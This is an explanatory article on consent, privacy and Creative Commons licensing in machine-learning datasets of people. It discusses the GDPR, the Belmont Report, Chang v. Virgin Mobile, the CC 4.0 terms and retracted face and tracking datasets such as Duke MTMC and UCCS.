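# Consent, privacy and open licences in machine-learning datasets about people

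## Whose permission a dataset of people needs

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test software. Many contain photographs, recordings or descriptions of people. The researchers and companies who assembled them often took the material from websites, or filmed it in public places, without asking the people in it. Some relied on an open licence, a standing permission that a copyright holder gives to everyone. The Creative Commons (CC) licences are the best-known kind. Since 2019, the creators of several prominent datasets have withdrawn them after public criticism. Much of the argument concerns what permission a dataset of people needs and who can give it.

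Hanley and colleagues (2020), in *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, use the term people-centric dataset for any image dataset of faces, people, or other scenes in which people appear. A collection of kitchen or street-corner images therefore counts if a person appears in any of them, whatever the curator (whoever selects, assembles and releases the dataset) intended. The idea extends easily to voice recordings and written profiles.

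### One photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of two friends in a park, with a child playing behind them, and posts it on a photo-sharing website under CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. A year later, a research team downloads the picture along with a million others, labels the faces and publishes the collection. A company then trains a model on it. The photographer agreed to reuse in advance, but the friends agreed, at most, to pose for someone they know. The child didn't agree to any of this, and probably nobody involved knows the child's name.

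Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, list the parties along such a path, building on a framework that Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, drew up to connect legal issues with each stage of a dataset's making. Applied to the park picture, the main roles look like this:

| Party | In the example | What this party can permit |
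|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The two friends and the child | Use of their own likeness and personal information |
| Copyright holder | The photographer | Copying and reuse of the picture |
| Uploader | The photographer again, though it could be an employer or a relative | Nothing beyond what the copyright holder has allowed |
| Site host | The photo-sharing website | Automated downloading from its pages, through its terms of service |
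| Curator | The research team | Use of the team's own labels and selection |
| Dataset user | The company | Use of the model it trains |

One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who takes a selfie and posts it is the data subject, copyright holder and uploader at once, which may be why people so easily confuse the roles. In the park example, the subject and the photographer are different people, and only the photographer grants the CC BY licence. If a cousin copies the picture and reposts it with a CC BY label, the cousin had no right to grant that licence.

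### Three separate questions

A curator who wants to use a picture of people has three questions to answer. The first is whether copyright law allows copying the picture. The second is whether privacy, publicity and data protection law allow using the people's likenesses or data. Publicity law covers the commercial use of someone's name or image. The third is whether the curator treated the people properly, which is a matter of research ethics and can remain open after the legal questions are settled.

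The licence covers copyright, provided that the curator credits the photographer. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "Creative Commons loophole" for the mistake of assuming that such a licence also gives the consent of the people shown. Similarly, if the two friends had signed a release but the photographer had reserved all rights, the curator would have their consent but no licence to copy the picture.

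Research-ethics review is equally narrow. In the United States, the committees that conduct it, called institutional review boards (IRBs), often do not count scraping public web pages as human-subjects research, so they may never review a project that does this. The project may still be subject to copyright and privacy law. Consent from the data subjects does not settle the ethical question either. Andrews and colleagues describe a study whose researchers obtained informed consent and trained a model to tell Chinese Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics still objected, because such a model could strengthen the surveillance of Uyghurs.

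Copyright still matters more in these disputes than its purpose would suggest. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, who argued that until lawmakers regulate face recognition, copyright may be the most effective way for people to resist the use of their faces. But the claim belongs to the copyright holder, so if the people in a photo object and the photographer does not, copyright does not help them. Levendowski and other scholars have also argued that most training on copyrighted works is probably fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, in which case the photographer could not stop it either.

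Curators can reply that the picture was already public. Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators for *Building Better Datasets*. A creator of LAION, a very large collection of web images with captions, told them that everything in such a dataset is on the open web and that people only lack a tool to reach it. A creator of C4, a dataset of web text, disagreed, saying that posting a sentence online does not mean agreeing to let a language model train on it and perhaps memorise it permanently.

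The legal scholarship that Hong and colleagues review supports the second view. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from, so a picture shared among friends can be publicly visible and still end up somewhere it should not. Other scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the idea that people have some protection when information about them is scattered and hard to find, and lose it when someone gathers that information into one searchable place. Practical obscurity seems to explain the park picture better, because a stranger could have found the picture only by luck before the research team did.

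### Personal data and biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Chapter I: General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The data need not include a name. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains in *Key data protection concepts* that data also counts as personal if someone can be identified from it indirectly, by any means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

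Under the GDPR, biometric data is a narrower category of personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms unique identification. The park picture is personal data if anyone could work out who the friends are, while a face template, the set of measurements that recognition software computes from a face, is biometric data. Andrews and colleagues treat every image containing a face as biometric data under the GDPR, which is broader than the regulation's definition. Statutes elsewhere define biometric data differently.

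The EU is negotiating whether to change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. In October 2026, White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

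### What informed consent consists of

The *Belmont Report* (1979), the standard American account of consent in research, divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It was written by a national commission created after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. For datasets, it helps to list scope and withdrawal as separate elements.

*Information.* The researcher explains the procedure, its purpose, its risks and its expected benefits, and invites questions. The commission suggested disclosing what "the reasonable volunteer" would want to know. It thought that neither the field's customary disclosures nor what a reasonable patient would want to know was enough, since a volunteer gains nothing necessary from taking part and may want to know much more before helping. The friends in the park are in the same position, and would want to know at least what the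 dataset is for and who will be able to download it.

Consent can be invalid if the explanation was too hurried or disorganised for the person to understand, even if it included every fact. The researcher has to make sure that the person has understood, and this duty grows with the risk.

Consent must be voluntary, so threats and excessive rewards invalidate it. A payment that is harmless for most people can unduly influence someone in need. Andrews and colleagues cite an attempt to correct racial bias in data by soliciting homeless people of colour.

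Hanley and colleagues note that agreeing to be in a dataset does not mean agreeing to every use of it. The curator therefore has to say which uses the agreement covers. The GDPR likewise requires consent to be "specific".

*Withdrawal.* The commission wanted researchers to tell participants that they could leave at any time. Under US federal rules, participants who leave must also not lose any benefits to which they are otherwise entitled (University of Nevada, Reno, 2021, *346. Consent and Early Withdrawal or Cessation of Participation*). This right means little in a scraped dataset. The curators of FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, offer an opt-out, but Andrews and colleagues call it hollow because people who never chose to be in the dataset may not know they are in it.

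For children, the commission asked for the permission of a third party who understands the child's situation. It also held that researchers should honour the child's own objection, unless the research offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues adapt this to images by requiring a guardian's consent and the child's assent, sought in language suited to the child. If the child refuses, that overrides the guardian's consent. A curator who downloads a picture with a stranger's child in the background cannot get even the guardian's consent.

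All of this assumes that researchers and subjects meet or at least correspond, but scraping collects data without any contact between them. Orr and Crawford found no clear way to obtain consent for scraped data. A creator of YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs and videos under Creative Commons licences, said of its privacy problems, "We only addressed them legally."

Some scholars doubt that consent is an adequate safeguard. Daniel Solove, as summarised by Hong and colleagues, argues that people face too many notices, and too many hidden inferences from their data, to choose meaningfully. This argument is strong against click-through notices but weaker against a curator who recruits people for one stated purpose and explains it to them, although no form can list everything that a later model might infer from a face.

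### How often curators asked

Hanley and colleagues reviewed 14 people-centric datasets that had been public. By 2020, their creators or hosts had taken down 11. That proportion is weak evidence about datasets in general, because the reviewers chose datasets that were widely used or had drawn prominent ethical criticism, and such criticism prompted many of the withdrawals. For one of the datasets, Brainwash, researchers used a webcam to record customers in a San Francisco café. For another, UnConstrained College Students, researchers photographed students from a distance on a campus. They presented the students' ignorance of the camera as part of the dataset's value, since nobody was posing.

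Scheuerman and colleagues studied 125 computer-vision datasets that show people and draw on public material. They selected these from a corpus of 2,227, taking the ten most cited, 27 that earlier projects had examined, and 88 at random. They then read each dataset's paper, website and licence for references to the people in it. Five of the datasets (4%) had been retracted, and the team could not find another nine. Ordinary people, as opposed to celebrities and public figures, appeared in 101.

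Two of the 125 datasets in the sample mention consent. FACEBOOK100's curators had permission from 50 data subjects, though it is unclear whether the friends who also appear in the dataset had agreed. Flickr1024's curators had permission from the copyright holders. A third group, the curators of TLL, had approval from the website's administrators. Only FACEBOOK100's curators are known to have asked the people in the pictures. The proportion would be higher across the whole field, because the sample leaves out datasets whose curators recruited participants. Some curators may also have asked for consent without documenting it, though this is hard to imagine for collections of thousands of strangers' photographs.

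Curators paid somewhat more attention to licences. Of the 109 datasets scraped from the web, 36 mention the copyright or licence of the original material, and eight use only Creative Commons works. Two datasets let copyright owners have images removed, and one let the people shown do so. Curators took more care over their own terms. Forty-eight datasets forbid commercial use and 16 disclaim the authors' legal liability, but only three forbid uses that violate ethics or the privacy of the people depicted.

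Some curators publish links instead of images, which in theory lets whoever posted a picture withdraw it by deleting it. But Scheuerman and colleagues observe that researchers often download everything once and never check the links again. When images are reused, it is even less clear that any original permission covers the new purpose. MS-COCO's creators built it for recognising objects and understanding scenes, but five other datasets in the sample took images from it for purposes ranging from detecting shadows to classifying emotions.

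MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset from Microsoft researchers, shows what withdrawal achieves at that stage. The researchers listed a million supposed celebrities, selected 100,000 and collected their pictures through search engines. The list included journalists, activists and outspoken defenders of privacy, many of whom would ordinarily be considered private people. Microsoft quietly retracted the dataset in June 2019. Copies kept circulating on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, and the number of papers citing the dataset rose from 239 in 2019 to 394 in 2021. A citation does not prove use, but other researchers had also built derivative datasets from the images, and those stayed online. Someone who wanted their face removed would have had to trace every copy and derivative, then ask the owners of any trained models to retrain them without it.

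## The Flickr photo in a Virgin Mobile advertisement: what an open licence grants

In late April 2007, a church youth counsellor in Fort Worth, Texas, photographed a 16-year-old girl at a car wash and posted the picture on Flickr under the CC BY 2.0 licence. That summer the picture appeared on a Virgin Mobile billboard in Adelaide. Machine-learning papers often cite the resulting lawsuit, *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*, as a warning that an open licence does not cover the people in a picture. The warning is sound, but it is based on the text of the licence, as no court ever ruled on the girl's privacy claim.

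### The advertisement and the lawsuit

The girl was Alison Chang and the photographer was Justin Wong. According to *Plaintiffs' Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Virgin Mobile Australia used more than 100 Flickr photographs in its campaign, all under Creative Commons attribution licences, and paid nothing for them. The brief gives Chang and Wong's side of the case, and they had good reason to make the campaign look bad. The advertisement with Alison's picture carried the slogan "Dump your pen friend". Neither she nor her parents had known that the picture was on Flickr, according to *Where Did You Get That Picture of Me?* (2007), a post on a law blog. She learned of the billboard when a friend emailed her a photograph of it.

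Wong and Alison's mother, Susan Chang, sued in September 2007. They claimed invasion of privacy and defamation on Alison's behalf. Wong claimed copyright infringement and breach of the licence on his own behalf, alleging that the company had failed to credit him. Out-Law News reported that the suit also named Virgin Mobile USA and Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation that writes the licences. *The Texas suit against Virgin and Creative Commons* (Ito, 2007) quotes Wong's complaint that Creative Commons had failed "to adequately educate and warn him". Virgin Mobile Australia replied that its use was lawful and in "the positive spirit of the Creative Commons Agreement", according to NBC News' *Virgin Mobile sued over Flickr image used in ad*.

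In *When Copyright and Privacy Collide*, the law professor Ramasastry (2007) expected Alison to win against Virgin. She argued that Wong could give away his copyright but "did not, and could not" give away Alison's right of publicity, so the company needed a signed release before using her face to sell phone services. Ramasastry thought the claim against Creative Commons would almost surely fail, because Alison had no licence with the organisation and so probably had no standing to challenge its terms.

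Wong's complaint had more merit than that prediction suggests. In February 2006, Creative Commons' one-page summary of CC BY 2.0 included the freedom "to make commercial use of the work" but did not mention privacy or publicity. A youth counsellor choosing a licence from that page could easily have overlooked both issues. The plaintiffs nevertheless dropped Creative Commons from the suit in November 2007. Its chief executive, Lawrence Lessig, then apologised for "any trouble that confusion about our licenses might have created" (Stern, 2007, *Creative Commons CEO Apologizes To Virgin Mobile*).

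On 16 January 2009 the federal district court in Dallas dismissed the case against the Australian company for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning that the court had no power over this particular defendant. The plaintiffs had offered three connections between Virgin and Texas, and internetcases' *No personal jurisdiction over Australian defendant in Flickr right of publicity case* gives the court's reasons for rejecting each:

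- Virgin had taken the picture from Flickr, which had servers in Texas. But the plaintiffs had not shown that this photograph was on one of them, and it could have been in Virginia.
- Virgin had a contract with a Texan, in the form of the licence. But the licence allowed use anywhere in the world and required nothing of Virgin in Texas, and Virgin had used the picture only in Australia.
- Alison had felt the harm in Texas. But Virgin had not aimed its conduct at the state.

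The court therefore did not decide whether Virgin had invaded Alison's privacy, defamed her or breached the licence. People who cite the case for the rule that commercial users of CC pictures need a release are relying on Ramasastry's prediction or on the advice Creative Commons drew from the dispute. Creative Commons' *Chang v. Virgin Mobile* recommends clearing publicity and privacy rights before reusing any work that shows people.

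The ruling on jurisdiction may be the more useful part for people in datasets. A curator can download a photo of someone on another continent as easily as Virgin did, and that person may have to sue where the curator is, under whatever privacy law applies there. Chang and Wong told the court that Australia did not recognise many of the protections available in the United States. They were arguing for the case to be heard in Texas, but their worry is reasonable.

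### What version 4.0 covers

Creative Commons offers six licences, all of which require credit to the creator. Some also forbid commercial use (NC), forbid sharing altered versions (ND) or require altered versions to carry the same licence (SA). The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2013. Its provisions on the people in a picture are the same in all six licences.

The Creative Commons licence text limits the "Licensed Rights" to copyright and closely related rights, such as those of performers and database makers, and only those the licensor "has authority to license". The photographer has no authority to license the likenesses of the two friends in the park, so even broader wording would not cover them.

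Section 2(b)(1) expressly leaves publicity, privacy and similar personality rights out of the licence. Under the same clause, licensors waive or agree not to assert any such rights of their own, "to the limited extent necessary" for others to use the work as the licence allows. Creative Commons explains in its FAQ that people who license a photograph of themselves may not later invoke their privacy to have it removed from further distribution. The same applies to people who license recordings of their own voices. If a photograph shows someone other than the licensor, that person's rights are unaffected, and the reuser has to ask them for permission.

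It is less clear how much the selfie-taker gives up. The waiver covers only what is needed to use the copyright permissions. Copying a selfie into a dataset plainly uses those permissions, but computing a face template from it may not, because copyright does not protect the measurements of a face. A selfie-taker could therefore argue that the waiver covers distributing the picture but not recognising the person in it. The waiver also applies only "to the extent possible", so it has no effect where the law does not let people sign such rights away.

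The final text does not name data protection law. A draft reproduced in Creative Commons' *BY NC SA comparison chart* (2012) listed it, along with privacy and publicity law, among the laws outside the licence that users would be responsible for following. In its answers on AI, Creative Commons now tells reusers to deal with privacy, research ethics and rules on data collection separately from copyright. It made a similar point in a 2019 statement on face recognition.

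Under section 5, licensors offer the material as is and give no warranty of title, non-infringement or anything else. So a curator who downloads a CC picture has no assurance that the uploader owned the copyright, let alone that the people in it signed a release.

### Earlier versions and the CC0 waiver

In the first version of the licence, CC BY 1.0, licensors warranted that, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the work did not infringe anyone's publicity rights or invade anyone's privacy. They could be liable for damages if a third party sued over a breach of that warranty. If Wong had used that version, Virgin might have tried to pass the cost of Alison's claim on to him.

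Creative Commons removed the warranty in version 2.0, which it launched in May 2004 with *Announcing (and explaining) our new 2.0 licenses* (2004). Critics had pointed out difficulties with the old clause, and in *Changes coming to Creative Commons warranties* the software developer Dan Bricklin (DanB, 2004) quoted the organisation's explanation that warranties would become "a matter of choice for the licensor". *4.0/Disclaimer of warranties and related issues* reports that the drafters of version 4.0 considered restoring the warranty because some community members wanted it. They decided against it, partly because of its chilling effect, and added a caution to the introductory text instead. An amateur would be unwise to guarantee the privacy of everyone in a holiday album, but without the warranty nobody from photographer to curator has promised anything about the people shown.

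Wong used Creative Commons' *Attribution 2.0* licence, which contains no clause on privacy or publicity and reserves every right that the licensor does not expressly grant. Creative Commons considers versions before 4.0 to include an implied waiver of the licensor's own privacy rights.

CC0 is a tool for giving up rights altogether, which Creative Commons classes as a public domain dedication, not a licence. The CC0 text lists publicity and privacy rights in a person's image among the rights that the owner surrenders for any purpose, including advertising. Someone who applies CC0 to a selfie therefore gives up much more than someone who applies CC BY 4.0. If the picture shows a friend, the friend's rights are unaffected, and the person applying CC0 disclaims any responsibility for clearing them or obtaining consents.

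| Text | Licensor's own privacy and publicity rights | Promise about other people shown | If the licensor has second thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 1.0 | Waiver implied, according to Creative Commons | No invasion of privacy, as far as the licensor knows after reasonable inquiry | Licence continues for the term of copyright |
| CC BY 2.0 | Waiver implied, according to Creative Commons | None | Licence continues for the term of copyright |
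| CC 4.0 licences | Waived as far as the licensed use requires | None | Licence is irrevocable |
| CC0 | Waived for any purpose | None | Waiver is irrevocable |

### An irrevocable licence and revocable consent

Research participants who have given informed consent can still leave a study, and the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. By contrast, a licensor under CC 4.0 can stop offering a picture, but anyone who already has a copy may keep using and sharing it until the copyright expires. Users lose the licence only if they break its conditions, and they get it back automatically if they correct the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

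A licensor who regrets releasing a photo under an open licence can ask users to remove the credit. A photographer can therefore have their name taken off a picture of a friend, while people can still use and share the picture.

Suppose a curator photographs volunteers with their consent, owns the copyright and publishes the pictures under CC BY. If a volunteer later withdraws, the curator can delete the file and leave it out of the next release, but cannot cancel the copyright permission of people who have already downloaded it. The volunteer still has whatever privacy rights the law gives, because the curator was the licensor and the volunteer waived nothing. If the volunteer had taken the picture, owned the copyright and licensed it, the waiver in section 2(b)(1) would also apply. Volunteers who submit their own photographs under CC BY therefore give up more than those the curator photographs,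 which probably neither side expects.

One way to reconcile the two is to make the consent as broad as the licence. The New Zealand Government's *NZGOAL Guidance Note 6* (2015) advises public agencies that if releasing a photograph of an identifiable person may put that person's rights at risk, they should either not release and license it or first obtain a model release as broad as the reuse rights in the chosen licence. For CC BY, the person would have to accept reuse by anyone, for advertising as well as research, for as long as the copyright lasts. Such a release would fix the legal mismatch, but the consent would be poorly informed because nobody could explain to the person what they were agreeing to. For most pictures of people, the guidance's other option of not licensing the picture seems better.

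### Whether a curator may add privacy conditions

A cautious curator might want to publish CC photographs on condition that nobody tries to identify the people in them, but section 2(a)(5)(B) of version 4.0 bars users from imposing extra terms that restrict what recipients may do under the licence. Version 2.0 contains a similar ban. In its answers, Creative Commons says without qualification that someone who receives CC material may not place additional terms on its reuse.

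The curator has an argument, because the ban protects the licensed rights, which are copyright and closely related rights. Identifying someone from a photograph is not in itself an act that copyright controls, so a condition against it arguably takes nothing away from the recipient. The argument is weaker if the condition also forbids copying the pictures for face recognition, or requires users to delete them on request, because the licence permits copying and keeping copies. A curator who wants withdrawal to lead to deletion would do better to start with pictures under another agreement.

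A curator's condition may have little effect even if it is valid, because every recipient of a CC picture automatically gets an offer directly from the original licensor. A company that dislikes the curator's terms can take the same picture from Flickr, or from anyone else who has a copy, under the photographer's licence alone. The same problem affects the many datasets whose curators forbid commercial use. If any of those datasets contain CC BY pictures, the photographers have already allowed commercial use of them.

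Curators have more freedom over what they add. They can choose the licence for a collection as a whole, although this does not change the licence on each picture, and they can set conditions on their own labels. They may also put CC pictures behind a password and vet the researchers who want access, but they cannot stop approved researchers from using and sharing the pictures as the licence allows.

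A curator who publishes links and labels without the pictures may not need the licence, because in some countries linking needs no copyright permission. A curator whose copying falls under a copyright exception may not need it either. Curators who do not need the licence are not bound by its ban on extra terms. But a copyright exception may not apply in every country where people use the dataset.

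Other conditions of the licence can also conflict with privacy. Someone who shares a CC picture has to keep the creator's name, if supplied, and a link to the original where reasonably practicable. A picture in a dataset may therefore lead to a page with names, dates and other pictures of the same people. The ND licences forbid sharing adaptations, so a curator may blur a face before release only if the blurred picture does not count as one. Copyright law in each country decides what counts, and Creative Commons describes the usual test as whether the change adds sufficient new creativity. Automatic blurring probably does not, in which case the curator may share the result. It is less clear whether a curator may share a picture in which someone has repainted the face by hand.

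### Royalty-free pictures and model releases

Curators who want firmer permission than Flickr offers sometimes turn to stock photographs, which agencies commonly sell under royalty-free licences. CC licences are also royalty-free, in that the user owes nothing for each use, but in the stock trade the term usually means that the customer pays once, or subscribes, and can then reuse a picture within the agency's terms without paying again. The fee covers copyright permission but does not by itself secure any permission from the person in the picture, who may never have dealt with the agency.

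The person photographed gives permission in a separate document, the model release. A guide hosted by Adobe explains that licensing stock requires a signed release for any recognisable person, because of their rights of privacy and publicity. For the park picture, the photographer would need a release from each friend and one from the child's parent or guardian, but probably not one for a blurred figure in the distance.

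Agencies also sell pictures without releases, usually marked for editorial use only, which covers news, commentary and similar purposes but not advertising. In Alison's case, Ramasastry likewise distinguished between a newspaper, which could have used her picture to illustrate an article about churchgoing teenagers, and a phone company, which needed a release to sell its services with it. An editorial-only picture can still be royalty-free, so a curator may buy ten thousand royalty-free pictures without getting a release from anyone in them.

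It is unclear which side of that line a training dataset falls on. According to *model release primer*, a photographer's guide, the usual test for needing a release is whether viewers could take the person for an advocate or sponsor of an idea, product or service. That test suits a billboard, but when a company trains a model on a million faces, nobody sees any of them endorse anything, so by this test no release is needed. The test was meant to catch false endorsement, though, and most people who object to being in a face dataset object to something else. It would also be a stretch to call the use "editorial" because nobody appears in an advertisement, particularly if the company sells the model.

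Releases that people signed before companies began training on stock pictures are harder still to interpret. In *Releases for photographs*, a 2010 discussion on a software project's mailing list, one photographer quoted a release that lets him "use, re-use, publish, and republish" pictures of the person who signs it. A company could argue that "use" is a broad word and that the person chose to sign the release. The person could reply that the neighbouring words are all about showing pictures to people, and that nobody signing in 2010 would have thought of a dataset. Both readings are plausible, and the outcome would depend on the rest of the release and the governing law.

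Permission to publish someone's portrait does not obviously include permission to compute a face template from it, and some laws on biometric data require separate consent. However a court interpreted an old release, the person did not give informed consent to machine learning if they had never heard of that purpose. A curator can avoid most of these problems by using a new release that names AI training and, if the dataset will be used for face analysis, names that separately.

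### When AI training needs no licence

CC licences apply only where someone needs permission under copyright. If an exception such as fair use already allows a use, the user can ignore the licence and its conditions. In May 2025 Creative Commons published a legal primer on what this means for AI. The announcement of the primer, *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), says that copyright law often permits AI training, so the licence conditions have "limited application to machine reuse". It advises creators that choosing a more restrictive licence is not an effective way to keep their work out of training, and may prevent uses they would welcome, such as translation.

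The primer's web version, also from Creative Commons, sets out two steps for developers. They first ask whether copyright applies, either because they copy works to prepare and train on a dataset or because the finished model has memorised parts of the works. If it does, and no exception covers their use, they ask which licence conditions apply. The conditions on credit, sharing alike and altered versions apply only when someone publicly shares the works or adaptations of them. The ban on commercial use applies to every use that needs permission, including private copying.

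A curator who publishes a dataset of CC BY photographs of people must credit the photographers, unless an exception applies, because publishing the photographs counts as sharing them. A company that downloads the dataset, trains a model on it privately and releases none of the photographs may not have to credit anyone.

Creative Commons also gives more cautious advice for developers who want to honour the licences, and expects this advice to go further than copyright law requires. Developers should link to the source of the dataset, avoid NC works if any stage of the project is for commercial gain, and not train on ND works. If they train on SA works and publicly share the model or outputs based on them, they should use the same licence. The advice concerns only the copyright holder's wishes, so a developer could follow all of it without contacting anyone in the pictures.

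Where training needs permission, the licence usually grants it. Version 2.0 covers media and formats "now known or hereafter devised", and Creative Commons holds that its licences extend to new technologies without special permission, provided that users follow the conditions. As far as copyright is concerned, Wong therefore licensed his picture for AI training in 2007, whether or not he knew about the technology.

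How often copyright law permits training remains in dispute. Creative Commons' general answers describe text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) as fair use in the United States "as a general matter". Its January 2026 issue brief, *Copyright & Generative AI Training*, is more cautious about generative models. It counts more than 50 American lawsuits and notes that US courts assess fair use case by case and may consider how the developer acquired the works and whether the model reproduces them. In most other countries, the existing rules are largely untested for generative AI at scale.

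In the European Union, exceptions for text and data mining allow people to analyse works they can lawfully access. One is for scientific researchers. The exception for other purposes, including commercial training, does not apply if the rightsholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Justin Wong is the rightsholder for the picture of Alison Chang, so he, not Chang, could opt out on the page where he posts it.

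## Duke MTMC: filming students under a research protocol

Researchers who shoot their own footage of people normally hold the copyright, so they need no licence. At an American university, they may still need approval from the ethics board. A team at Duke University had that approval in March 2014, when it recorded about 2,000 people walking across campus. It later put the video online as Duke MTMC, a dataset for research on tracking people. Duke took the dataset down in April 2019, after the board found that the team had neither collected nor released the data as approved.

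### What the board approved

Eight cameras each recorded 85 minutes of video on a single day, when the researchers knew students would be changing classes. MTMC stands for multi-target, multi-camera tracking, in which software follows many people at once and must recognise someone who leaves one camera's view and enters another's. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, and the researchers presented the dataset in a paper in September 2016.

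Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told the newspaper that the board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that researchers could get only on request. The team filmed outdoors and put the data on an open website. Carlo Tomasi, a computer science professor and co-author of the paper, took full responsibility in a letter to The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidelines, but had "failed to consult them at critical junctures".

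The team did follow the board's instruction to put posters at every entrance to the recording area. The posters described the research and gave an email address and a phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. Nobody got in touch, but this is weak evidence that people agreed, because some may not have noticed the posters and a student late for class may have had no practical way to avoid the area. If the posters matched the approved plan, they also did not indicate that strangers would be able to download the video. The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) noted that Tomasi did not mention consent forms.

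Putting the data on an open website probably did more harm than filming outdoors. Moving outdoors exposed more people to the cameras, including some on their way into the university chapel. But Schoenfeld said Duke had no way of knowing what people had done with the data. If researchers had needed to ask for it, the team would at least have known who had copies.

Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, identified some of the dataset's users from published papers. They included two Chinese military academies, researchers supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, and researchers at SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk, companies that have supplied Chinese police with face recognition software. Harvey points out that they all used the dataset for its stated purpose, advancing multi-camera tracking, so a condition limiting use to that purpose would have excluded none of them.

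Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in who the people were. But other researchers cropped individual pedestrians out of the video to make a new dataset, Duke MTMC-ReID, and pictures of the same people eventually went into QMUL-SurvFace, a benchmark for recognising faces at low resolution.

### A café webcam and a telephoto lens

The Stanford researchers behind Brainwash took their images from a webcam livestream set up by the owners of a San Francisco café, rather than filming anyone themselves. They used the images to train software that finds heads in a crowd. The dataset contains 11,917 images from three days in late 2014, with 81,973 heads marked (Harvey, *Brainwash Dataset*, 2021). In *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (The Stanford Daily, 2020), a university spokesperson said that the ethics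 board did not require informed consent for existing public images of this kind, and that Stanford applies less scrutiny when its researchers have not created the raw data. Whether the researchers had to ask the customers for consent therefore depended on who had installed the camera, even though this made no difference to the customers. Stanford removed the dataset in June 2019.

The ethics board at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs approved the UnConstrained College Students dataset. In 2012 and 2013, Terrance Boult, a computer science professor, used a camera with an 800 mm lens to photograph more than 1,700 people from an office window about 150 metres away (Harvey, *UnConstrained College Students Dataset*, 2021). Boult said the board approved the study because it took place in public and did not identify people (Schmidt, *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology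 not ready*, 2019). He also said that asking for permission would have defeated the purpose, because faces change slightly when people know about a camera. But researchers at the University of Maryland, working on the same project, used a similar method and did get permission.

Boult also said he had held the pictures back until the students would have graduated. He told KUNC that he had waited five years (*Study On Colorado Springs Campus Took Secret Pictures To Enhance Facial Recognition*, 2019). Schmidt reports four years, and Harvey found papers from 2016 that used the dataset, three years after the last photographs were taken. The delay did little to protect staff who still worked on the campus.

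Boult suspended the dataset in April 2019 and invited people to come forward if they wanted their pictures deleted. He said he could not remove them himself because the images were too poor to recognise everyone. Five years later, the University of Zurich used the data again for its *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*. The organisers corrected the labels and offered more than 85,000 faces to approved teams, whose software had to pick out 1,000 people on a watchlist from everyone else on the sidewalk. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) presents this as research for surveillance applications.

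### The Common Rule, applied to one proposal

Suppose a university lab with a federal grant wants to film people crossing a campus courtyard, number each person so that software can learn to follow them between cameras, and publish the video. It has to work through the Common Rule, the US policy on human-subjects research, whose current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. The rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so the grant brings the courtyard study under it. A company filming the same courtyard with its own money would generally be outside it. (Duke's and Boult's boards worked under an older version. The current one has applied since January 2019.)

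The lab must first establish that its work is research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rule excludes journalism and oral history about particular individuals, but a tracking benchmark meant for publication easily qualifies.

The lab then has to work out whether the people in the courtyard are human subjects. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them. Interaction means communication or personal contact. If the lab recruited volunteers and asked them to walk across the courtyard, they would be human subjects even though the setting is public. If it films strangers without speaking to them, they are human subjects only if the footage is both private and identifiable,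 so the rule may not apply.

Information about behaviour is private if the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it. Information provided for a specific purpose, such as a medical record, is also private if the person can reasonably expect it not to become public. Few people in an open courtyard would expect a telephoto lens, but they know that others can see them, so a review board would probably call the footage public.

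Information is identifiable if the researcher knows who the person is or could readily find out. Boult's answer that his team was not identifying people is therefore incomplete, because the test also covers whether the team could readily have identified them. Boult himself said the main privacy risk was that someone could recognise a face and learn where that person had been. A lab filming its own campus could probably identify many of the people from staff pages alone.

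The lab would be unwise to settle these questions without its ethics board. EFF, the digital-rights group, has accused researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, of compiling a dataset of tattoo images without first seeking the required determination of whether the work involved human subjects.

If the board does find human subjects, the study may still be exempt. One exemption covers the observation of public behaviour, including video recording, provided that the study meets at least one of three conditions:

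- The researchers record the information so that nobody can readily work out who the people are.
- Disclosure outside the research would not reasonably put people at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, employment, education or reputation.
- The people are identifiable, but the board has carried out a limited review and found adequate protection for their privacy and the confidentiality of the data.

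Clear video of faces would be unlikely to meet the first condition. Footage of people crossing a courtyard would seem to meet the second easily, unless it showed someone entering a clinic. A dataset that anyone can download could hardly pass the limited review, which is also not available for research with children.

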